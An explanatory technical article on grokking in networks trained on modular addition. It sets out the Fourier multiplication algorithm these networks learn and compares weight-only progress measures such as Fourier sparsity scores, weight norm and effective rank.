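# Weight-only progress measures for grokking in modular arithmetic networks

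## Modular addition, delayed generalization and the algorithm the networks learn

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. For thousands of training steps, the network answers every training example correctly but does badly on other examples. Then its accuracy on those other examples climbs to nearly 100%. The effect is clearest in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which are also among the few networks whose computation after training researchers have worked out in detail. Researchers have therefore searched the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for signs that generalization is coming. Three possible signs can be measured without test data: how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, how large they are, and how many independent directions they use. How informative each one could be depends on the task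 and on the algorithm that solves it.

### The task and the delay

Addition modulo P adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by P. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. There are P possible remainders, called residues, and therefore P² ordered pairs to add. The best-studied network uses P = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of the pairs and tests it on the rest.

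Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, usually a one-hot vector, which is a list of P entries with a 1 in the number's position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding doesn't indicate that 4 comes between 3 and 5. The network is trained on some cells of the addition table and tested on the rest. It can fit the training cells by memorizing each answer separately, which doesn't help with the test cells, or by computing something that works for the whole table.

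Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the OpenAI team found it after accidentally leaving a small network to train far longer than usual. In their main example, they trained a network on half of the pairs for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out pairs barely changed before step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. To make the delay clearer, they ran this example without weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. They used weight decay in most other runs, and it more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalize, compared with most of the other interventions they tried.

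Not every task of this kind leads to grokking. When Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized the training data but did not generalize within their training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. Such runs are useful for testing warning signs of grokking, because a sign that also appears in networks that never generalize is weak evidence that generalization is coming.

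Researchers date the jump by grokking onset, the first step at which test accuracy passes a threshold, but the threshold varies between studies. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) use 90% in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) use 95% in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, and count a run as grokking only if test accuracy reaches that threshold at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%.

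### The standard transformer

Much of the evidence comes from a single network design, a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of symbols. Here the sequence is a, b and an equals sign, and the network produces its answer at the position of the equals sign.

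1. The embedding matrix W_E, of size 128 by 113, turns each number into a vector of length 128. Column a of the matrix is the vector for a. The network adds a learned vector that marks the position in the sequence.
2. Four attention heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the two numbers.
3. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows, with 512 neurons. Each takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and replaces a negative result by zero, a function known as ReLU.
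4. An output matrix W_out turns the 512 activations back into a vector of length 128.
5. The unembedding matrix W_U, of size 113 by 128, turns that vector into 113 scores, or logits, one per possible answer. The answer with the highest score wins.

There is no nonlinearity between the last two steps, so the MLP affects the scores only through the product W_L = W_U W_out, a 113 by 512 matrix called the neuron-logit map. The skip connection bypasses the MLP, but accuracy did not change when Nanda and colleagues set it to zero. Two networks can therefore have the same W_L and behave the same way even if their W_U matrices differ.

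The training set holds 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and every step uses all of them, so each step is one epoch. The optimizer is AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. Together, the learning rate and weight decay shrink every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that receives no gradient from the loss therefore halves in about 700 of the run's 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, but test accuracy approaches 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

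Whether generalization is delayed depends on the amount of training data. In the same design, the network grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, it generalized immediately, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

### The two-layer MLP

Other studies drop the attention heads. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reduced the network to two weight matrices with one layer of hidden neurons between them. The input is the one-hot vectors for a and b, placed end to end. Each hidden neuron adds its weights for a and b and squares the sum, and the second matrix turns the neurons' outputs into one score per answer. This network grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay or other regularization. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularization, so whether grokking needs regularization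 such as weight decay depends on the set-up.

These networks differ in what serves as the embedding. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) split the first matrix into two blocks, one for each input number, and treat each block as an embedding. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same first-layer weights to both numbers, in a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Truong and colleagues keep a separate embedding matrix of width 128 in front of 256 hidden neurons. Where there is no separate matrix, the first-layer weights serve as W_E, and the output layer serves as W_L because it connects the neurons directly to the scores.

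### Waves and directions

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of P numbers as a sum of waves. Let the list be x_0, x_1, …, x_(P−1), with one entry per residue, and write w_k = 2πk/P. The wave cos(w_k n) goes through k full cycles as n runs once around the residues. To find how strongly the list follows that wave, multiply the two entry by entry and add up:

A_k = √(2/P) · Σ x_n cos(w_k n)

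B_k = √(2/P) · Σ x_n sin(w_k n)

Both are needed because a wave can start anywhere in its cycle. The sum A_k² + B_k² is the power at frequency k, whatever the starting point. On whole numbers, frequency P − k gives the same waves as frequency k up to a sign, so an odd P has only (P − 1)/2 distinct frequencies besides the constant term, which is three for P = 7 and 56 for P = 113. With this scaling, which He and colleagues use, the powers plus the square of the constant term add up to the sum of the squared entries, so the transform divides that sum by frequency without changing the total.

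Two lists modulo 7 show the extremes. The list cos(w_2 n) has all its power at frequency 2. A list with a single 1 and six 0s spreads its power evenly over the three frequencies, with 2/7 at each and the remaining 1/7 in the constant term.

For a matrix, the Fourier transform is taken along the dimension indexed by the numbers. Each of the 128 rows of W_E has one entry for each of the 113 inputs. Transforming every row and adding the powers across rows gives one power per frequency. In W_L, each neuron has a list with one entry for each of the 113 possible answers, and the transform is taken over that list.

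The singular value decomposition concerns directions instead of frequencies. It writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

where the v's are perpendicular directions among the inputs, the u's are perpendicular directions among the outputs, and both have length 1. Piece i picks out the part of the input along v_i, stretches it by the singular value σ_i and sends it out along u_i. By convention the singular values are never negative and come in descending order. The rank of M is the number of them above zero. In a trained matrix hardly any are exactly zero, so the useful information lies in how fast they fall off. Their squares also add up to the sum of the squared entries.

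A wave at frequency k, whatever its phase, is a weighted sum of one cosine list and one sine list, so a matrix that contains only five frequencies has rank at most ten. But a matrix of rank ten may contain more than five frequencies, because one built from ten arbitrary lists can have power at every frequency.

### Fourier multiplication

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their network adds angles instead of numbers. It represents the number a as the angle w_k a on a circle, so adding P to a leads back to the same point on the circle, just as it leaves the remainder after division by P unchanged.

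In the first step, W_E supplies cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b) for a few frequencies k. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these and combine the products. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b, so that α + β is w_k(a+b), the angle of the sum. The two combinations are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For each candidate answer c, the output step computes

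cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)

The cosine and sine of w_k c are fixed numbers for each c, so this last step is a weighted sum whose weights W_L can store. The result reaches its maximum, 1, when c equals a + b modulo P. W_L then adds these results over the frequencies the network uses.

Take a = 3, b = 5 and P = 7, with frequency 1. The angles are 3/7 and 5/7 of a full turn. The first has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the second has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. Combining their products gives cos(w(a+b)) = 0.623 and sin(w(a+b)) = 0.782, which are the coordinates of 1/7 of a turn, the angle for the number 1. The output step uses these values to produce the first column of scores below. The second column adds frequency 2, and the third also adds frequency 3.

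| Candidate answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but its margin over the highest wrong answer is only 0.38. The margin rises to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three, because the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

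Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. Frequency 14 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the answer 8 places away a score of 0.998. Every other frequency has the same flaw at some other distance, because 113 is prime. Frequency 35 has a value of −0.990 at distance 8, so adding it nearly cancels the score there. Both frequencies are above 0.96 at distance 16, where a third frequency, 52, helps. With equal weights on the five frequencies that the trained network uses, the total is 5 at the correct answer, about 1.4 at distance 8 and about 2.6 at distance 16.

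A network could also widen a margin of 0.002 by multiplying all its scores by a thousand, but that takes large weights, which weight decay discourages. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) say their small MLP for addition modulo 67 settled on several frequencies because using several let it lower its loss without larger weights.

### Where the products come from

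Neither a matrix nor a ReLU neuron multiplies two inputs, so the second step of the algorithm requires some explanation. The MLP of Gromov is the simplest case. Suppose that a hidden neuron's weights are waves of one frequency, so that on the pair (a, b) its input is cos(wa + φ_1) + cos(wb + φ_2), where φ_1 and φ_2 are the starting points of the two waves. Squaring the sum produces the cross term 2 cos(wa + φ_1) cos(wb + φ_2), which equals

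cos(w(a+b) + φ_1 + φ_2) + cos(w(a−b) + φ_1 − φ_2)

The first part is the wave that the algorithm needs. If the neuron's output weights are also a wave, cos(wc + φ_3), with φ_3 = φ_1 + φ_2, the starting points cancel and the neuron contributes a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). It also contributes unwanted waves, but these keep their starting points, which differ between neurons, so over many neurons they average out while the wanted wave adds up. Gromov derived these weights by hand and found that training produces approximately the same ones.

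ReLU(x) is half the sum of x and |x|, and the |x| term works like a square because it treats positive and negative inputs alike. To test how much this matters, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on all pairs modulo 23, then replaced the activation function in the trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, chance level for 23 answers, with x or x³.

In the transformer, attention does part of the multiplication. Each attention head multiplies a vector by a proportion, and both depend on the input numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that the proportions in each of the four heads follow a wave of a single frequency. In two heads, the vectors concentrate on that same frequency, so the heads' output contains the products needed for the addition formulas. The other two heads mainly amplify the output of W_E.

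### Evidence that the trained network works this way

In the finished transformer, W_E has appreciable power at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The rest of the network hardly uses the sixth, so a frequency's presence in the embedding doesn't show that the network relies on it. W_L consists almost entirely of the key frequencies, since ten lists, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size.

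The activations also fit the algorithm. Each of the ten lists in W_L corresponds to one direction in the space of the 512 neurons' activations. Along each direction, the activity follows cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)), which accounts for 93% to 98% of its variance. Nanda and colleagues also fitted the logits with a sum of the five predicted waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)), using one coefficient per frequency. This sum explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits.

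A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation. They therefore also ran ablations, in which they deleted parts of the computation and measured the resulting loss. The loss is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Assigning equal probability to 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
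| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by the fitted sum of five waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions of the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The main evidence is in the last row, where the network does worse than uniform guessing without the ten directions. The improvements in the middle rows are small in absolute terms because all these losses are tiny, but they indicate that whatever lies outside the key frequencies is leftover noise. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it.

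Four more runs from different random starting weights also relied on three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between runs. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. The key frequencies therefore depend on the individual run, not the task. In the simpler MLP, He and colleagues traced the choice of frequency to the starting weights. When these are small, the frequencies in a neuron compete, and the one with the largest initial amplitude and the best-aligned starting points comes to dominate.

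Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reanalyzed the published transformer checkpoint and confirmed that it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. They then varied its inputs continuously between whole numbers. Exact multiplication of the underlying complex numbers would turn a tiny circle of inputs into another circle, but the network turned it into an ellipse, typically about twice as long as wide. The formulas therefore describe the network's computation well on the whole numbers it has to add, but only roughly between them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also argues that the original analysis established what the MLP's activations represent but did not explain how the ReLU neurons compute it. The ablation results stand despite both points, but they do not show that every network must solve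 the task this way, and some use a different trigonometric method.

The evidence is similar for MLPs. Sager and colleagues trained networks modulo 31 under many combinations of optimizer and error signal, and every combination that grokked produced the same kind of Fourier computation. In the two versions they compared most closely, a fitted trigonometric function could replace the network and still classify every held-out pair correctly. The algorithm does not fix the number of frequencies. The transformer uses five of the 56 possible frequencies. In the wide MLP of He and colleagues, each neuron settles on one frequency, but the 512 neurons together cover all 11 that exist modulo 23. The power summed over the layer therefore need not favour any frequency, even though each neuron's weights form a nearly pure wave.

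## What counts as a weight-only progress measure

A network that ends up adding by Fourier multiplication must build that algorithm during training, but its test accuracy stays low for thousands of steps. A progress measure is a number meant to track the algorithm as it forms. The term comes from work on a different task, and later authors changed its meaning when they applied it to grokking.

### Hidden progress

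Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parities. Each input is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the entries at k fixed positions, which the network has to discover. For most of training, its error stays close to the 50% of random guessing, and then it drops quickly to zero. None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, which is evidence against a blind search for the right positions, even though the error curve resembles that of one. A blind search has no memory, so its expected remaining time would never shrink, and some lucky runs would succeed almost at once.

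Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict how much more training the network needs. In plain gradient descent, that state is just the weights. They point out that the definition is broad enough to include the number of steps taken so far by a program that works through a fixed list of candidate positions.

Their own example is more informative. It is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

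ρ = max |w_t − w_0|

Noise in the updates moves each weight a distance that grows like √t, where t is the number of steps. The weights on the relevant positions also get a steady push in one direction, which moves them a distance that grows like t. After enough steps, this push dominates ρ, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. Barak and colleagues found that ρ grew in a way that noise alone could not explain, even while the loss was flat. Computing ρ requires only the current and starting weights.

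When Nanda and colleagues applied the idea to grokking, they described hidden progress measures as quantities that precede a sudden change, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly than it does. They credit this description to Barak and colleagues, but it differs from the formal definition. A step counter can help predict success without being causally linked to it. Conversely, a quantity can precede the jump without showing when it will happen, and Nanda and colleagues say they lack a theory that would predict the timing in advance. They also used a different method from Barak and colleagues, who motivated their measure with a theory of training. Nanda and colleagues first worked out the finished network's algorithm and then looked for its parts at earlier stages of training.

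*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a third definition, in which a progress measure is a function of the parameters and the step number that shows whether the phenomenon has occurred. The definition doesn't require the measure to detect the phenomenon early. Test loss qualifies, because for a fixed test set it is a function of the parameters. "Weight-only" therefore has to restrict how the measure is computed. A weight-only progress measure is computed from the parameters without running the network on any data, and is meant to track the formation of the generalizing algorithm.

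### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues' two main measures are not weight-only, because both use the network's scores, which they split into a part that uses the key frequencies and a remainder.

Write L_c(a, b) for the score of answer c on the pair (a, b). For each c, these scores fill a P by P table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of P² terms, each the product of a wave in a and a wave in b, where a constant counts as a wave. Every key frequency k contributes four terms in which both waves have that frequency:

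cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b), sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b), sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b)

The coefficient of the first is (4/P²) Σ L_c(a, b) cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), summed over all pairs, and the others follow the same pattern. With five key frequencies there are 20 such terms out of 12,769. Let K_c(a, b) be their sum and m_c the average of L_c over all pairs. Then:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the scores are m_c + K_c(a, b), so that only the key frequencies and the constant remain.
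- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the scores are L_c(a, b) − K_c(a, b), so that only the key frequencies are missing.

Two idealized networks show why this split is useful. The first is a pure memorizer trained on 30% of the table. It gives a score of 20 to the correct answer on each training pair and 0 to everything else, so its training loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Its scores spread over the whole Fourier spectrum, so removing the 20 terms lowers the correct score by only about 0.5, and the excluded loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only those terms leaves almost nothing of the scores, so the restricted loss is about 4.2, not far below the 4.73 of uniform guessing. The second network's scores consist entirely of the five waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)). Restricting leaves these scores unchanged, and excluding sets them all to zero, which gives a loss of 4.73. A network that moves from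 memorizing to Fourier multiplication should therefore show a falling restricted loss and a rising excluded loss.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) uses earlier versions of excluded and restricted loss. Its excluded loss removes one frequency at a time. Its restricted loss, called trig loss, keeps only the waves in a + b, although the four products can also form waves in a − b. The trig loss curves for the training and test pairs are almost identical, which suggests that the filter removes whatever the network has learned about particular training pairs.

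Both losses depend on key frequencies identified after training. Nanda and colleagues find these by transforming the neuron-logit map W_L of the finished network and selecting the frequencies with appreciable power. They can then compute the losses on earlier checkpoints. The key frequencies differ between runs, so those from one run can't be reused for another. Excluded loss can be computed without knowing the key frequencies by calculating it separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. Nanda and colleagues report that this variant gives broadly similar curves.

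The variant still needs data because its coefficients are sums over all pairs, including the test pairs. Even excluded loss, which is measured only on training pairs, therefore depends on the network's outputs on test inputs. Nanda and Lieberum acknowledge this for their version and suggest that fitting the coefficients on the training pairs alone would probably be enough.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the weight norm and the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components of W_E and W_L. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a matrix's Fourier components are spread across frequencies, regardless of which frequencies dominate. Neither measure requires input pairs or a list of key frequencies, so an experimenter could compute both during training without knowing how the run will end.

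### Data, basis and final solution

A measure can require up to three kinds of knowledge: data to run the network on, a natural basis for the task (here, the waves over the residues), and the solution this run will reach.

| Measure | Data | Task's natural basis | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier sparsity (Gini coefficient or IPR) | No | Yes | No |
| Weight norm | No | No | No |
| Effective rank | No | No | No |
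| Restricted loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excluded loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in the variant that takes the largest value |

The norm and the effective rank don't depend on the choice of basis because they are computed only from a matrix's singular values, which stay the same under any rotation of its inputs or outputs. Fourier sparsity does depend on the basis, and a rotation that turned every wave into an arbitrary list of numbers would change it greatly.

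Knowing the basis in advance is a considerable advantage. Nanda and Lieberum did not expect a Fourier algorithm and discovered it by reverse-engineering a trained network, so for that first network the basis was known only in hindsight. It is prior knowledge for later networks on the same task, but a new task may have no known basis to start from.

Knowledge of the task can also enter less visibly. Gu and colleagues propose a measure that uses no data and no Fourier transform, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

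MED = (1/P) Σ ‖W_E(i+1) − W_E(i)‖

Here W_E(i) is column i, and the last number counts as a neighbour of 0. The formula builds in the assumption that the usual order of the numbers matters. Suppose an embedding modulo 113 places the numbers on a single circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 0.056 apart at frequency 1, but 2.0 apart, nearly opposite each other, at frequency 56. Both circles represent addition equally well, yet their MED values differ by a factor of 36. The Gini coefficient is the same for both, because it does not depend on which frequency holds the power.

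A measure that assumes nothing about the task may still need data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) groups several measures that assume no task structure. One uses the sparsity of the weights, while another analyzes statistical dependencies among activations and so requires inputs. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) includes a borderline case, which sets 10% of the weights to zero and compares the outputs before and after. It probes the weights but needs inputs to do so. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, count directions in two ways. They compute the effective rank from singular values alone, but they also count how many directions a matrix needs to keep the network's outputs within 10%, which requires running the network on test inputs.

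### From a moving number to a forming circuit

Suppose that a weight-only number starts to move while test accuracy is still low. To conclude that a generalizing circuit is forming, meaning a set of weights that together carry out a general algorithm, one needs four premises:

1. The number moves before the test loss falls.
2. It stays still in networks that never generalize.
3. It is causally tied to the circuit.
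4. It identifies which algorithm is forming.

Smoothness, which Nanda and colleagues ask for, is not on the list of requirements. A gradual change is easier to follow, but a sudden change would be just as good a warning if it came early enough.

A progress measure should start to change before the network groks. A number that measures, to six decimal places, how closely the waves in W_L match perfect cosines might fail this test. It might stay flat while rough waves form and rise only later, when the network already answers every test pair correctly and training is only refining the weights. It would then be useless as a warning, even though it could be closely tied to the right algorithm. Whether a measure counts as early also depends on the reference point. If it starts to change when test accuracy is 30%, it comes before a grokking onset defined at 95%, but after accuracy has started to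 improve.

Tracking how much of a network's starting weights remains would not show whether the network will generalize. Weight decay of 0.1% per step steadily erases those weights, so the amount left would fall well before every late jump in test accuracy, but it would fall at the same rate in a network that memorizes forever.

Mehendale and Chopra use as controls MLPs trained on randomly permuted labels, where there is no rule to find, and transformers that had memorized the real task but not generalized after 25,000 steps. Most of these transformers had weaker weight decay than usual. The random labels make the cleaner control because a transformer with weak weight decay may be building the circuit slowly, so a change in the measure may not be a false alarm. Nanda and Lieberum found that cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.01 made grokking take 60 times as long but did not prevent it.

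A progress measure also needs a **causal tie** to generalization. Suppose the embedding matrix has an extra column for a symbol that never appears in any example. In transformers trained with weight decay, which grok, the column's size halves about every 700 steps, starting long before test accuracy rises. In transformers trained without weight decay, which only memorize, the column doesn't change. Its size passes both of the previous tests, at least with these controls, because weight decay drives both the shrinking and the generalization. But the network never uses the column, so resetting it would have no effect on generalization.

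Mehendale and Chopra argue that timing without interventions cannot establish cause. Intervening means forcing the measure up or down and checking whether generalization comes sooner, later or not at all. A measure may change because the circuit is forming, in which case forcing it would not affect generalization, but it would still be a reliable sign that the circuit is forming. Gu and colleagues raise a related objection, that existing progress measures capture properties that weights have once weight decay has made them small, without a proof that small weights must have those properties. If small weights can lack a property, a circuit can form without any change in the measure that tracks it.

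**Identifying the algorithm.** In a network with separate first-layer weights for a and b, one could measure how similar the two sets of weights are. Suppose this similarity rises early, rises only in networks that go on to generalize, and contributes to their success. The rise would show that the network treats the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) alike. Fourier multiplication does this, but so do a lookup table that stores each unordered pair once and any method for modular multiplication. Nanda and Lieberum note that this symmetry lets a network memorize the addition table about twice as efficiently. The rise would therefore be compatible with several algorithms, including the lookup table, which cannot answer a pair unless that pair or its reverse was in the training data.

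## Fourier sparsity of the embedding and output weights

Fourier multiplication needs only a few frequencies, so a network that adds this way can have weights with almost no power at most frequencies. Fourier sparsity is how much of a matrix's Fourier power, taken over the input or output numbers, is concentrated in a few frequencies. Random starting weights spread their power almost evenly, so sparsity should rise as the algorithm forms. How far it rises depends on the formula used to measure sparsity, and on whether that formula is applied to a whole matrix or to one neuron at a time.

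### One strength per frequency

For the transformer's embedding matrix W_E, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Compute A_k and B_k in each of the 128 rows, for every frequency k from 1 to 56.
2. Add up A_k² + B_k² over the rows. The total, S_k, is the power of frequency k.
3. Take the square root of S_k. This is the norm, or strength, of frequency k.
4. Condense the 56 strengths into one sparsity score.

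For the neuron-logit map W_L, the transform runs over the possible answers, and the sum in step 2 runs over the 512 columns, one per neuron. This again gives 56 strengths.

Summing over the rows of W_E makes S_k independent of the network's internal coordinates. The 128 values of A_k form a vector, as do the 128 values of B_k, and S_k is the sum of their squared lengths. Rotating the 128-dimensional space changes the individual rows, which have no particular meaning on their own, but not these lengths. Each column of W_L belongs to a neuron with its own ReLU, so it also makes sense to score those columns individually.

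### Three scores of concentration

The Gini coefficient, which Nanda and colleagues apply to the norms from step 3, measures inequality. For n strengths x_1, …, x_n it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n Σ x_i)

The Gini coefficient G sums the absolute differences between all pairs of frequency strengths and divides by 2n times the total strength, where n is the number of frequencies. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant therefore leaves G unchanged. If K frequencies have strength x and the rest have strength zero, the double sum contains 2K(n − K) differences of size x and the denominator is 2nKx, so G = 1 − K/n. With five equally strong frequencies out of 56, G is about 0.91.

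The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from physics, where it measures how localized a wave is. Gromov brought it to modular arithmetic. Let q_k be the share of the total power at frequency k. Then

IPR = Σ q_k²

With K equally strong frequencies, each share is 1/K and the IPR is K · (1/K)² = 1/K, or 0.2 when K = 5. The reciprocal of the IPR therefore gives the effective number of frequencies in use.

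The simplest score is the share of power in the k strongest frequencies, often the top five. It is easy to read, but k is arbitrary. If K frequencies have equal power and the rest have none, the top-five share is 5/K once K exceeds five. A share of 75% could therefore come from five frequencies plus noise, or from six or seven without noise.

The following table compares the scores on five made-up spectra with 56 frequencies.

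| Spectrum | Gini of norms | Gini of powers | IPR | Top-five share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 equal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Five equal with 75% of the power, the rest spread evenly | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 75% |
| Five equal, the rest empty | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 100% |
| One with 90% of the power, four sharing 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 100% |
| One frequency | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 100% |

The Gini coefficient responds mainly to the weak frequencies, and the IPR to differences among the strong ones. In the second row, each of the 51 weak frequencies has only 3% of a strong frequency's power but 18% of its norm. A Gini coefficient computed from norms therefore stays low during training until the weak frequencies have lost most of their norm.

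If the entries of W_E are independent Gaussians, summing over 128 rows evens out the chance differences between frequencies, so before training the Gini coefficient is about 0.05 for powers and 0.025 for norms. A single random neuron has no rows to sum over, so the Gini coefficient of its powers is already about 0.5 before training, although its IPR is only about 0.035. A Gini coefficient of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of structure in a matrix, but it is no evidence of structure in a single neuron.

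### Why a perfect wave can score one half

Published IPR values are hard to compare because they follow different conventions. The formula above combines sine and cosine, so a pure wave has an IPR of 1. The usual complex Fourier transform has P entries, and a real wave at frequency k appears at both k and P − k, with half the power in each. Its IPR is then (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and K frequencies with equal power give 1/(2K). Doshi and colleagues report an IPR range of 1/P to 1. If they use the complex transform and P is odd, only a constant list can reach 1.

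He et al. keep the sine and cosine coefficients separate. A pure wave with phase φ has shares cos²φ and sin²φ, so its IPR is cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ. This is 1 for a pure cosine and 1/2 for an equal mixture, even though shifting a wave doesn't make it less periodic. The phases in their trained network are close to uniform, so a network of perfect waves with those phases would have an average IPR of about 0.75. Gromov avoids this problem by plotting the IPR of his exact solution next to that of the trained network.

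### Frequency density and coefficient ratio

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, proposed two further measures. Both use the norm of the cosine coefficients at frequency k, here written ‖μ_k‖, and the norm of the sine coefficients, ‖ν_k‖. For an odd P with m = (P − 1)/2 frequencies, the first is the Fourier Frequency Density:

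FFD = (1/2m) · (number of k with ‖μ_k‖ > ½ max ‖μ‖ + number of k with ‖ν_k‖ > ½ max ‖ν‖)

The FFD is the fraction of waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest wave of the same type (sine or cosine). A low value means that a few frequencies dominate. The cut-off makes the FFD insensitive to weak noise. If power is split equally between sine and cosine, the FFD is 5/56, or about 0.09, for both the second and third spectra in the table.

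The second measure, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, is not a measure of sparsity. It compares sine with cosine at each frequency and averages the result:

FCR = (1/m) · Σ_k min(‖μ_k‖/‖ν_k‖, ‖ν_k‖/‖μ_k‖)

The FCR is 1 when sine and cosine are equally strong at every frequency, and near 0 when each frequency has almost only one of them. Every frequency counts equally, however weak, so in a network that adds with five of 48 frequencies, the other 43 terms come from frequencies it doesn't use. Random weights in 128 dimensions give an FCR of about 0.93, so a high FCR in such a network is not a sign of structure.

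Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs, and averaged the results over three random seeds. In W_E, the FFD fell and the FCR stayed high for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the FFD stayed at 1.0 and the FCR fell. Both measures fell for ab + b, which combines multiplication and addition. The FFD did not change for a² + ab + b², which did not generalize late in these runs.

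The two matrices can also differ in sparsity within one network. For sums of powers such as aⁿ + bⁿ, W_E behaved as it does for multiplication, while W_L became sparse as it does for addition. For (a + b)ⁿ, the pattern was reversed. A score from one matrix alone could therefore fail to detect the structure.

Furuta and colleagues did not work out the multiplication algorithm, but number theory suggests a candidate. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of a single base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 5 with base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 have exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. A network could use waves over the exponents instead of over the numbers. For example, a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 as the exponent increases, with the entry for 0 set to 0, is the list 0, 1, −1, −1, 1 in the usual order of the numbers. Its ordinary Fourier transform has power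 2 at each of the two frequencies, all of it in the cosines. This matches the pattern for multiplication, where every frequency is present and cosines dominate. A matrix with a flat spectrum can therefore be highly ordered in a different basis.

Furuta and colleagues treat a fall in either measure as a sign of progress. With two measures, it is more likely that one falls by chance, so the test is strict only if the experimenter names the relevant measure in advance, which for addition is the FFD.

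### Sparse matrices and sparse neurons

A matrix can be dense in frequencies even when every neuron is sparse. In the MLP of He and colleagues, for example, the neurons together cover all 11 frequencies. If each frequency had the same number of equally strong neurons, the matrix would have a Gini coefficient of 0 and an IPR of 1/11, while each neuron would have an IPR of 1. An experimenter who computed only the matrix score would wrongly conclude that no sparse structure had formed.

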